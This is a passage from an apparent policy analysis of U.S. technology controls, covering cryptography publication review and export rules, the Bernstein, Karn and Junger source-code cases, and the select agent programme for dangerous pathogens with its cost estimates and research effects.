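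In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine to look for a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge the need for secrecy. It recommended a voluntary trial in which authors sent manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but the panel's advice would not be binding. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

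By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It saw a security problem in two, and resolved both with the authors. The review therefore caused little friction, though this does not show that it prevented any harm. Wallerstein leaves open whether such a review could work in other sciences, but points out that cryptography was unusual because the field then had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. The NSA still worried that the review might miss a "blockbuster" paper. A later law-review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that the system had failed and called for legislation.

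AI companies faced a similar question in December 2026. On 5 December Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. As in 1981, private researchers accepted official advice on publication, but the joint statement mentions no written procedure, outside panel or right of appeal. The NSA, which in 1981 had wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption methods, now urged organisations to adopt stronger ones quickly. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders cannot easily check that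 assessment without the companies' methods. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the week's mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described two other attacks, neither of which affected systems in use, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

### From the munitions list to the Commerce Department

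In the 1980s encryption moved into ordinary products such as word processors and cash machines, and its place on the munitions list became harder to defend. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on a compromise under which the State Department would quickly approve mass-market programs for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

The length of a key limits how well it can resist someone who tries every possibility. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values:

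40 bits: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys  
56 bits: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion keys, or 65,536 times as many

A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. A limit on key length therefore left foreign buyers some protection against ordinary eavesdroppers, but little against an intelligence agency. As computers became cheaper, many others could break these keys too. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

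In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). He said that encryption abroad could harm national security and foreign policy, and that international criminals could use it to threaten public safety. But he also recognised that people increasingly used it for legitimate privacy, and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) left only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the munitions list. All other encryption came under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), Commerce's rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

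The President also made the new controls harder to challenge than most others in the EAR. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, officials had to consider foreign availability. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), issued as Executive Order 13026, set that duty aside for encryption. The President determined that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that neither the public nor a court could examine the question without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote in licensing disputes, giving law enforcement a formal role alongside the intelligence agencies.

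Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) issued the detailed rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), on 30 December. It required a licence for all destinations except Canada unless a product qualified for easier treatment.

| Product | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One review, sometimes within seven days | Release from the special encryption controls |
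| Products with keys up to 56 bits and no key recovery | One review and an approved plan to develop or market key-recovery products | Export without individual licences until the end of 1998 |
| Key-recovery products | One review and, normally, an approved agent to hold the keys | Export without individual licences |
| Other encryption | Licence application | Case-by-case decision |

Key recovery means that someone other than the user, called a recovery agent, keeps a spare key or the information needed to rebuild it. Under the rule, officials with legal authority had to be able to read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". This would help the police read stored files and wiretapped messages. It also created a new target for thieves, who could get many users' keys at once by breaking into a recovery agent's system.

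The condition on 56-bit products was unusual for an export control because a company could sell one product abroad only if it promised to develop or promote a different one that the government preferred. The company had to submit a plan covering its research, its marketing and how soon it would name a recovery agent, and officials checked its progress every six months before renewing permission. The government was using export law to influence the domestic market, which Congress had never agreed to regulate.

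The 1996 rule treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export, unless the site checked that each recipient's computer was in the United States and took other precautions. But anyone could send the same source code (the form of a program that people write and read) abroad in a printed book without a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of the code for PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt the software. The EAR ordinarily treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The 1996 rule exempted encryption software from this treatment, so giving the code to a foreign student in an American classroom was not in itself an export.

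The bureau used the military and foreign affairs exemption to issue the interim rule without prior notice and comment. The rule took effect immediately, and the bureau accepted comments until 13 February 1997. Congress had let the Export Administration Act expire in August 1994, so the bureau issued the rule under the President's emergency powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

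### What the controls cost

OIRA reviewed the 1996 rule as a significant regulation, and the Bureau of Export Administration prepared a cost-benefit analysis. According to GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997), the bureau estimated that the government would spend $1 million on 13 staff in fiscal year 1998 and that companies would spend $591,850 on paperwork. The bureau did not estimate what companies would spend to develop and market key-recovery products. It described the benefits to electronic commerce, law enforcement and national security but did not quantify them. GAO's summary mentions no estimate of lost sales.

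The bureau classed this as a major rule, but the costs it measured came to less than $2 million, far below the usual $100 million threshold. The figure may be low partly because the bureau used existing restrictions as its baseline, arguing that the rule involved "no new curtailment of exports" since the State Department had already controlled the same products. The estimate therefore included no cost for those restrictions, although no one had analysed their costs when they first applied.

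*Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981) studied the options for the Commerce Department, including the effect of government constraints on exports and research. In 1995 Commerce and the NSA completed a joint study of the international market for encryption software, which they released in January 1996. Commerce surveyed foreign markets, while the NSA examined 28 foreign programs and found some of them less secure than their makers advertised. The study found that American companies still dominated the world software market, but that customers could not easily measure security, so a foreign product labelled with a strong method could win a sale even if it was badly made. Export controls might also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software. Commerce's summary gave no dollar total for American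 companies' losses.

In 1993 Congress requested a second official study, which the National Research Council published in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. A 16-member committee wrote it under Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. Most of the members received security clearances and classified briefings, and they concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without the secret evidence. This contradicts the premise behind the President's order on foreign availability. The committee found the cost of the controls hard to estimate confidently, but thought they affected at least a few hundred million dollars of sales a year. That figure was a judgement based on market evidence and industry testimony, and it was an estimate of the sales affected, not of the certain loss to the economy. The committee recommended relaxing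 the controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit products easy to export.

Industry estimates were much higher. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, warned in the winter of 1995–96 that American companies could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. It reasoned that a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption might buy a whole computer system from a non-American supplier. The loss would be far smaller if most customers valued other features more than encryption.

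In 1998 Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank that drew much of its money from companies, put the total cost at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. They added up lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, and savings that businesses would miss by moving online more slowly. Their estimate comes to about $7 billion to $19 billion a year, far more than the council's lower bound. Much of the difference comes from the effects beyond lost encryption sales, which they estimated by guessing how quickly internet commerce would grow and how much export rules would slow it.

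In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Of these, 167 used strong methods that the export rules restricted. One author worked for the research arm of Network Associates, which sold encryption software, and industry groups used the results in their campaign. Still, the count is more dependable than the loss forecasts because it listed named products that critics could check. It did not measure how many copies each product sold or how securely its makers had built it, and the earlier NSA tests suggest that the missing information about security matters.

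None of these studies put a dollar value on the intelligence or police evidence that the controls preserved, so even a reliable figure for lost sales could not have shown whether the controls were worth keeping. The studies' influence on the rules is also uncertain. The 1996 policy allowed exports of 56-bit products, as the National Research Council had recommended a few months earlier. But it attached the key-recovery condition, although the council had advised the government to go slowly on such systems. Ten months after the Commerce and NSA study appeared, the President told officials that they could disregard foreign availability.

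Another harm from the export limits emerged only in 2015. Many programs from the 1990s included a weak "export" setting so that they could communicate with foreign versions, and developers left it in place long after the law had changed. In March 2015, researchers at Microsoft and in France and Spain announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker force some modern connections to use the old, weak encryption. Scans by the University of Michigan initially found that about 37% of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable. In May, another team announced a related flaw called Logjam, which initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Software companies share the blame, because they had had fifteen years to remove the old settings. But neither flaw would have existed in this form without the export limits, and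 none of the 1990s estimates included this kind of harm.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Courts could not review the government's decision to list an item as a weapon, and export licensing was exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so people who wanted to publish encryption code relied mainly on the Constitution. They argued that source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint.

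Philip Karn, an engineer, brought the first lawsuit, over the government's different treatment of printed and electronic code. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, without a licence, but it then classed a floppy disk containing source code from the book as a munition. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn. The judge refused to review the classification and assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but held that the government was controlling what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding it, because the controls had moved to the Commerce Department. The 2000 rule then made the dispute largely pointless. *Karn v. Department of State* therefore left only one trial judge's opinion on rules that have since been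 replaced, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

Daniel Bernstein had more success challenging the controls. As a mathematics student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get prompt review by a judge. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the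 panel limited its ruling to source code and explicitly excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules and the case returned to the trial court. The court dismissed the lawsuit in October 2003 after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work, though Rozenshtein describes the ending as a settlement. The panel opinion has no legal force, and Judge Patel's rulings do not bind other courts. The case is still influential because later judges have borrowed its reasoning, but Rozenshtein denies that this reasoning protects model weights.

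Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 1998 a trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that the code was mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed this on 4 April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The holding still binds federal trial courts in those four states, which makes *Junger v. Daley* the strongest precedent of the three. But it is narrow, because the court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version of the rules, and said the government could still regulate code for its function if the regulation served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

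Treating code as speech might provide little protection against regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from distributing it. Neither the Supreme Court nor any appeals court has let stand a ruling that export licensing of encryption was unconstitutional.

### Congress and the liberalisation of 2000

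Members of Congress tried repeatedly to relax the controls by statute. In 1993 Maria Cantwell, whose district in Washington State included Microsoft, introduced a bill to exempt mass-market software. She dropped the exemption in July 1994 after Vice President Al Gore promised her that the government would study the market. In 1997 Bob Goodlatte of Virginia proposed the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have allowed most exports and barred compulsory key recovery. Five House committees considered it and produced conflicting versions. The intelligence committee's version would have extended key-recovery requirements to encryption sold inside the United States, as the FBI wanted. In the Senate, a rival bill by John McCain and Bob Kerrey also promoted key recovery.

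Goodlatte tried again in 1999 with a bill that attracted more than 250 co-sponsors, a majority of the House, but it never received a floor vote. Congress therefore neither approved the encryption controls in detail nor ended them. The failed bills still raised the risk that Congress would impose a broader change than the security agencies could accept.

The administration had already begun to loosen the controls. In 1998 it made exceptions for banks, health companies and online merchants, among others, and dropped the demand for key-recovery plans on 56-bit products. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced a much larger change, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after one technical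 review. A company could start selling to these users 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless officials objected. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post freely available source code online after sending the bureau a copy or its internet address.

The government kept the parts of the system most useful to intelligence agencies. Exporters still needed licences to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the government kept its embargoes on seven countries. The reviews let officials examine many new products before foreign users received them, and sales reports showed where some of those products went.

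Historians and lawyers have credited the courts, commercial pressure, foreign competition and election politics with this change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, says his case changed the export rules. The timing partly supports this. When the White House announced the policy, the Ninth Circuit panel's opinion was four months old and had not yet been withdrawn, so the government risked losing at the Supreme Court. The exemption for published source code also covered the activity that Bernstein and Junger wanted to protect. But neither case required the government to lift controls on finished commercial products, which made up most of the market. The decision in *Junger* came almost three months after the new rule took effect and cannot have caused it.

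Commercial interests explain the breadth of the change better. In the 2000 rule, the bureau promised American companies "new opportunities to sell their products in the global marketplace". It also reported companies' fears that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged. The availability of foreign encryption strengthened the argument, because when controls blocked a sale that a foreign company could make instead, the American company lost money and the buyer still got encryption. By 1999 it was hard to argue that American rules alone could keep strong encryption from foreign users. Yet officials had known about foreign products since at least 1995, so the existence of those products does not explain why the government waited until 1999.

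Politics probably explains the timing. A majority of the House had endorsed a bill that the administration opposed, and Gore was preparing to run for president with support from the technology industry. Key recovery had also attracted few customers, so officials had little to gain from making it a condition of export. Commercial pressure, backed by the threat from Congress, seems to have been the main cause of the new policy, while the lawsuits best explain its generous treatment of published source code. These conclusions are inferred from the sequence of events and the contents of the rule, and officials may have given more weight to the risk of losing in court in their internal deliberations.

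## Rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins: the select agent program

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the federal government considers dangerous enough to control individually. They include Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the poison ricin. Anyone in the United States who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register and pass security checks, unless an exemption applies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers agents that threaten animals and plants. The two agencies share control of agents that threaten both people and animals. Select agents are easier to lock up than the software and knowledge that the encryption rules tried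 to contain, which anyone could copy, because they are physical material, although microbes can also multiply.

### From transfers to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria from an American culture collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues trace the first federal controls to this case. Congress ordered the controls in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The rules covered transfers between laboratories, so a laboratory that already held anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register.

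The weakness of this approach became clear in autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators suspected that the spores came from a laboratory, but the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal records, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and certain citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, usually called the Bioterrorism Act, extended the controls on transfers to cover possession and use as well, and added agents that threaten agriculture. As APHIS (2005) explained in its final rule, the Act required officials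 to keep the agents away from terrorists and other criminals while making sure that scientists could still get them for research and education.

The HHS Secretary decides which agents belong on the human-health list. The Act's criteria are an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, how well treatments and vaccines work, and anything else the Secretary considers appropriate. In June 2002 CDC convened about 20 federal bodies, including the health agencies, the FBI and the CIA, to apply these criteria. Commenters later asked CDC to publish a summary of the risk data behind each listing. CDC declined, saying that the scientific literature already described the dangers.

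CDC did give reasons when people disputed particular agents, and one dispute shows how much judgement the list involves. Commenters wanted CDC to drop herpes B virus, which monkeys carry, because it had infected at most 50 people in seventy years and doctors could treat it. In 2005 CDC kept the virus on the list because it caused severe disease, grew in large quantities and could infect people through the air. In 2012 the agency removed it, citing the small number of infections and the available treatments.

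The agencies put the first rules into effect before settling the arguments about them. They published initial lists of agents and toxins in August 2002 and detailed requirements in December, both as interim rules. The requirements were phased in between February and November 2003. The FBI could not finish its background checks in time, so the agencies issued provisional permits. CDC held a public meeting and received 110 written comments before it completed *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the final rule on human-health agents, in March 2005.

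### What a laboratory must do

A certificate of registration covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts three years. The laboratory appoints a responsible official, who must have the authority to ensure that everyone follows the rules. This official must apply for an amendment before the laboratory changes anything on its certificate.

The FBI does a security risk assessment of the responsible official, the people who own or control a private laboratory, and everyone who could access an agent. It mainly checks whether they fall into any of the categories that make someone a restricted person. Commenters asked for a way to exempt legitimate researchers in these categories, but CDC replied that the Act gave it no power to do so. A researcher can challenge only factual mistakes. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run together, had 8,902 active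 assessments in 2024 and denied access to 18 people. So few denials could mean that the checks deter unsuitable people from applying, or that hardly any would apply anyway.

Each laboratory also writes a security plan based on an assessment of its own site, with stronger protection for more dangerous agents. CDC changed several details of the rule in response to public comments. The interim rule had required laboratories to inspect every package that entered or left. Universities called this impractical, and the final rule required inspections only for suspicious packages. CDC stopped requiring a record of when people left, but tightened the rules on moving agents between rooms after commenters warned that someone could leave a package unattended. It refused to let scientists without clearance work unescorted where they could reach the agents, because allowing this would "defeat the purpose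 of the Act".

Laboratories need separate approval from the HHS Secretary for restricted experiments, which include making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors or vets use to control the disease it causes, and creating DNA that produces especially lethal toxins. One commenter wanted to add experiments that make agents resistant to vaccines, help them survive longer in the environment, or turn them into powders and aerosols. CDC left these out of the 2005 rule and promised to seek comments before adding any. Other commenters thought the list should be in guidelines, which officials can change faster, but CDC preferred a regulation because it gives laboratories clear notice.

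Laboratories must keep an inventory of agents in long-term storage, get approval for each transfer, and immediately report any theft, loss or release. A commenter pointed out that the inventory can miss theft by insiders, who can take a tiny sample from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The missing vials that laboratories report are more likely to reflect old counting errors. CDC still kept the reporting requirement, reasoning that it could not respond in time to losses that laboratories did not report.

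Inspectors from the two agencies visit laboratories to check compliance. In 2024 they carried out 196 inspections among 230 registered organisations. The programme received no reports of theft and nine reports of losses, eight of which turned out to be record-keeping problems. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a category that includes accidental exposures of staff, but none caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. The agencies did not suspend or revoke any registration. In 2025 inspectors issued 164 final reports, which took an average of 19 working days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). These figures suggest that the programme handles accidents and paperwork well, but they provide little information about deliberate theft, which a thief would try to hide.

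### Tier 1 and later changes

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked for about thirty years at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access to anthrax, and a check of criminal records would not have stopped him.

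The government responded with stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. In Executive Order 13546, issued in July 2010, President Obama told HHS to create a top level, called Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. He also acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research, and told officials to consider shortening the select agent list.

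CDC (2012) carried out the order after two rounds of public comment. It put 11 agents in Tier 1, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Laboratories must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and must keep monitoring those staff afterwards. Laboratories must also have at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the agents. CDC removed or partly excluded 13 other agents and toxins from the controls and added three viruses.

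One of the additions was the virus behind SARS, which had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 in 2002 and 2003. When CDC first proposed listing it in 2009, all ten commenters objected, arguing that the burden would drive experts away from useful work. CDC agreed with three later commenters who supported the listing and pointed out that the virus no longer circulated in nature and had escaped from laboratories. It counted 119 organisations that held the virus, 42 of which were not registered for any select agent. Most of these had to register, destroy their samples or give them to a registered laboratory.

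The list can be slow to change. CDC took almost ten years to remove three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. It asked in 2015 whether to remove them and proposed doing so in 2016, but decided in January 2017 to leave the list unchanged, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2017). That rule instead tightened the requirements for killing agents before sending them to less secure laboratories, because the Defense Department had shipped anthrax samples that might still have been alive. CDC asked about *Brucella* again in March 2020. Of 335 commenters, 325 wanted at least one species removed and two wanted to keep them. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) removed all three species, effective 16 January 2025.

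CDC can add agents much faster. It used interim final rules to add a close relative of the anthrax bacterium in September 2016 and laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 in November 2021. The 2024 rule also moved Nipah virus, which causes deadly brain infections, into Tier 1. Officials have more reason to hurry when adding agents than when removing them, because an agency that omits a dangerous agent may be blamed for an attack, while leaving a harmless one on the list mainly burdens laboratories.

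CDC left the administrative half of its 2024 proposal for a separate rule. It proposed part of that half again in September 2026, as the training company Learn Laws reported in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Since 2003, laboratories without the right registration have found select agents in their possession at least 100 times, often in samples left by former staff or labelled with outdated names. In 2014, for example, government scientists found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. CDC now wants to make clear that laboratories must report such discoveries immediately, on a dedicated form. The comment period ended on 9 November 2026.

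Federal funding rules add further controls. In August 2026 the Society of Environmental Journalists summarised reactions to a new policy on risky, federally funded pathogen research (*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would support. Private laboratories can avoid such conditions by refusing federal money, but they must still follow the select agent rules.

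### What the rules cost

CDC wrote a regulatory impact analysis for the 2005 rule, and the White House budget office reviewed the rule under Executive Order 12866. CDC estimated that laboratories would spend $36 million in the first year and $14 million in each later year. Spread over 20 years at a 7% discount rate, the extra $22 million in the first year adds about $2 million a year, which gives CDC's main estimate of $16 million a year. The average annual cost per laboratory ranged from $15,300 to $170,000, depending on the type of laboratory.

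These estimates were much lower than CDC's 2002 estimate of $106 million for the first year, which exceeded the $100 million threshold for an economically significant rule. The agency lowered the figure mainly because fewer laboratories had registered than it expected, so there were fewer staff to check and fewer transfers to approve. It could also use the costs laboratories had actually paid under the interim rule, a better basis than the forecasts in most impact analyses.

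Universities still thought the estimate was too low. In the rule's "Economic Impact" section, CDC reported that about eight commenters had objected. Some expected to pay $1 million to $4 million in the first year and up to $700,000 a year after that. CDC answered that the $4 million estimate came from a state university system with ten schools, so the cost per school was close to CDC's own estimate. Another university estimated a one-time cost of more than $1 million, about 40% above CDC's model. CDC disregarded this estimate because the university had not provided enough detail to check it.

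The main disagreement was over research that the rules would prevent. One commenter argued that the rules would cost far more than $100 million a year if CDC counted lost productivity and other indirect effects. CDC admitted it had not put a value on these effects but thought they would be small. About 200 organisations had given up or destroyed their agents instead of registering, while 350 had registered with CDC. The agency believed most of the 200 no longer needed the agents. Some had finished their projects, and others were hospitals that could test their equipment with safer microbes. CDC also expected other universities to take over any research that stopped.

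CDC's explanation is plausible, but CDC supported it with examples and its experience of the registration process, and cited no survey of the organisations that left. Its cost data also came from laboratories that had decided to stay, and the laboratories with the most to lose from the rule may already have left.

The agency put no dollar value on the benefits, which it described as "clear, although difficult to quantify". It used the 2001 attacks to illustrate what a release could cost:

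- more than $23 million to decontaminate a Senate office building
- about $2 billion in lost revenue for the Postal Service
- up to $3 billion for the Postal Service to clean its buildings and buy equipment to sanitise mail.

CDC did not estimate how much the rule would reduce the chance of another attack, so its analysis could not show whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

The analysis for the 2012 changes had similar limits. It counted 365 registered organisations, 292 of which held Tier 1 agents. Background checks would cost about $432,000 a year, information security up to $2 million a year, and the measures for Tier 1 agents between $2.8 million and $4.4 million. CDC acknowledged that it lacked ready information on what individual sites would need to do when it proposed the changes. It again described the benefit only as a lower likelihood of a release.

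For the 2017 rule, CDC calculated that each organisation would spend 10 to 20 more hours a year on records and reports. At $33.40 an hour, the total for all organisations was $80,000 to $160,000 a year. That implies about 240 organisations, a third fewer than in the 2012 analysis. The total covers only paperwork, although a laboratory may also have to run experiments to prove that its method of killing an agent works.

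### A break-even example

CDC's figures are enough for a break-even calculation of the kind that Circular A-4 recommends. Using the highest estimates for the 2012 measures and the losses from the 2001 attacks:

Yearly cost: $0.43 million + $2 million + $4.4 million ≈ $6.8 million  
Loss from one attack: $2 billion + $3 billion ≈ $5 billion  
Break-even point: $6.8 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 0.14 percentage points a year

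The 2012 measures would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented one attack like that of 2001 about every 730 years. If such attacks would otherwise happen once every 50 years, an annual probability of 2%, the measures would need to stop about one in fifteen, beyond any that the 2005 rule already prevented.

The same calculation for the 2005 rule shows how much depends on the research costs that CDC left out:

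| Costs included | Yearly cost | Required cut in annual probability | Equivalent to preventing one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 measures, highest estimates | $6.8 million | 0.14 points | 730 years |
| 2005 rule, CDC's estimate | $16 million | 0.32 points | 310 years |
| 2005 rule, if indirect effects bring the total to $100 million | $100 million | 2 points | 50 years |

At a 2% annual probability of attack, the 2005 rule's benefits easily exceed its costs on CDC's estimate. But if the critic was right about the indirect costs, the rule would have to prevent every attack to break even.

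The $6.8 million figure is uncertain. It cautiously assumes that laboratories pay the whole Tier 1 amount every year, though some of that money probably goes to barriers and alarms that they buy once. If none of the Tier 1 amount recurred, the yearly cost after the first year would fall to about $2.4 million, and the required reduction to about 0.05 points. But the figure leaves out the government's own expenses, the costs for laboratories that had to register because of the new listings, and any research that the rules delayed or ended.

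The $5 billion loss estimate has problems too. Some of the Postal Service's $2 billion in lost revenue went to other delivery companies, so it was not a loss to the country as a whole. Excluding the full $2 billion raises the required reduction for the 2012 measures to about 0.23 points. The estimate also omits the five deaths, but even at $10 million each they would add only 1%. A much larger omission is the possibility of a worse event, such as a smallpox epidemic. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but smallpox does, and an epidemic could cost hundreds of times as much. Almost any of these rules would then pass the test.

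### Effects on research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) provides the best available measurement of the laws' indirect burden on research. It compares publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control.

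Many of the findings contradicted the universities' fears. After 2002 the number of papers and authors grew, new researchers continued to enter the field, and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The most striking change was that each million dollars of US funding produced far fewer papers, so the cost of a paper rose by a factor of roughly two to five.

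The rules probably explain only part of that increase. After the anthrax attacks, the government greatly increased biodefence funding, and much of it paid for new laboratories, equipment and vaccine development, which do not quickly lead to papers. A sudden rise in funding usually makes each paper more expensive even without new rules. The control does not account for this effect, because *Klebsiella* research did not receive a similar increase in funding. The study also covers only two of the dozens of listed agents, and counts papers without measuring their value.

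Berger and DiEuliis's team held discussions with researchers, safety staff, public health laboratories and companies that had to follow the rules. The project, sponsored by the US Air Force Academy, covered the 2012 and 2017 changes to the select agent rules and separate federal policies on research that others could misuse. Many institutions had reduced how many people had access to select agents and cut back on visiting scientists to save money on personnel checks. Some had stopped select agent research, citing the cost of security and growing paperwork. Participants also described long waits to clear new staff and colleagues who left the field out of frustration.

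Berger and colleagues recommend that cost estimates include any experiments a laboratory needs for its records or inspections, even if the rule does not explicitly require them. The 2017 estimate left these out and counted only hours of paperwork. They also point out that a scientist who gives up a regulated agent may move abroad and take the expertise along. In 2005, CDC had assumed that another American university would take over the work.

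By its own account, the study was based on interviews with a small number of people, could not determine how common each problem was, and did not try to measure the effects. Some of the information was second-hand, and people burdened by a rule have reasons to emphasise the burden. The cases explain how the rules could harm research, but they do not provide the number missing from CDC's analysis. Turning the publication study's result into a yearly cost would require separating the effect of the rules from that of the funding, which neither project did.

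The number of registered organisations has fallen from 365 in the 2012 analysis to 230 in 2024. Some laboratories may have given up this work because of the regulatory burden, but mergers, finished projects and a shorter list of regulated agents could also explain the decline. The number may fall further, because the three species of *Brucella* that CDC has removed from the list were the most commonly registered agents under its supervision in 2024.

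### Three criminal cases

Laboratories can challenge the select agent rules in court under the ordinary standards of the Administrative Procedure Act, and CDC said in 2005 that laboratories need not file an administrative appeal first. But the best-known cases are criminal prosecutions, which did not test whether the rules were reasonable.

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents investigated. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges against him, including lying to the FBI and smuggling plague samples into the country. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and smuggling but convicted him on 47 other charges. Most concerned money from research contracts, and three concerned a package of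 plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. He received a two-year prison sentence, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2005.

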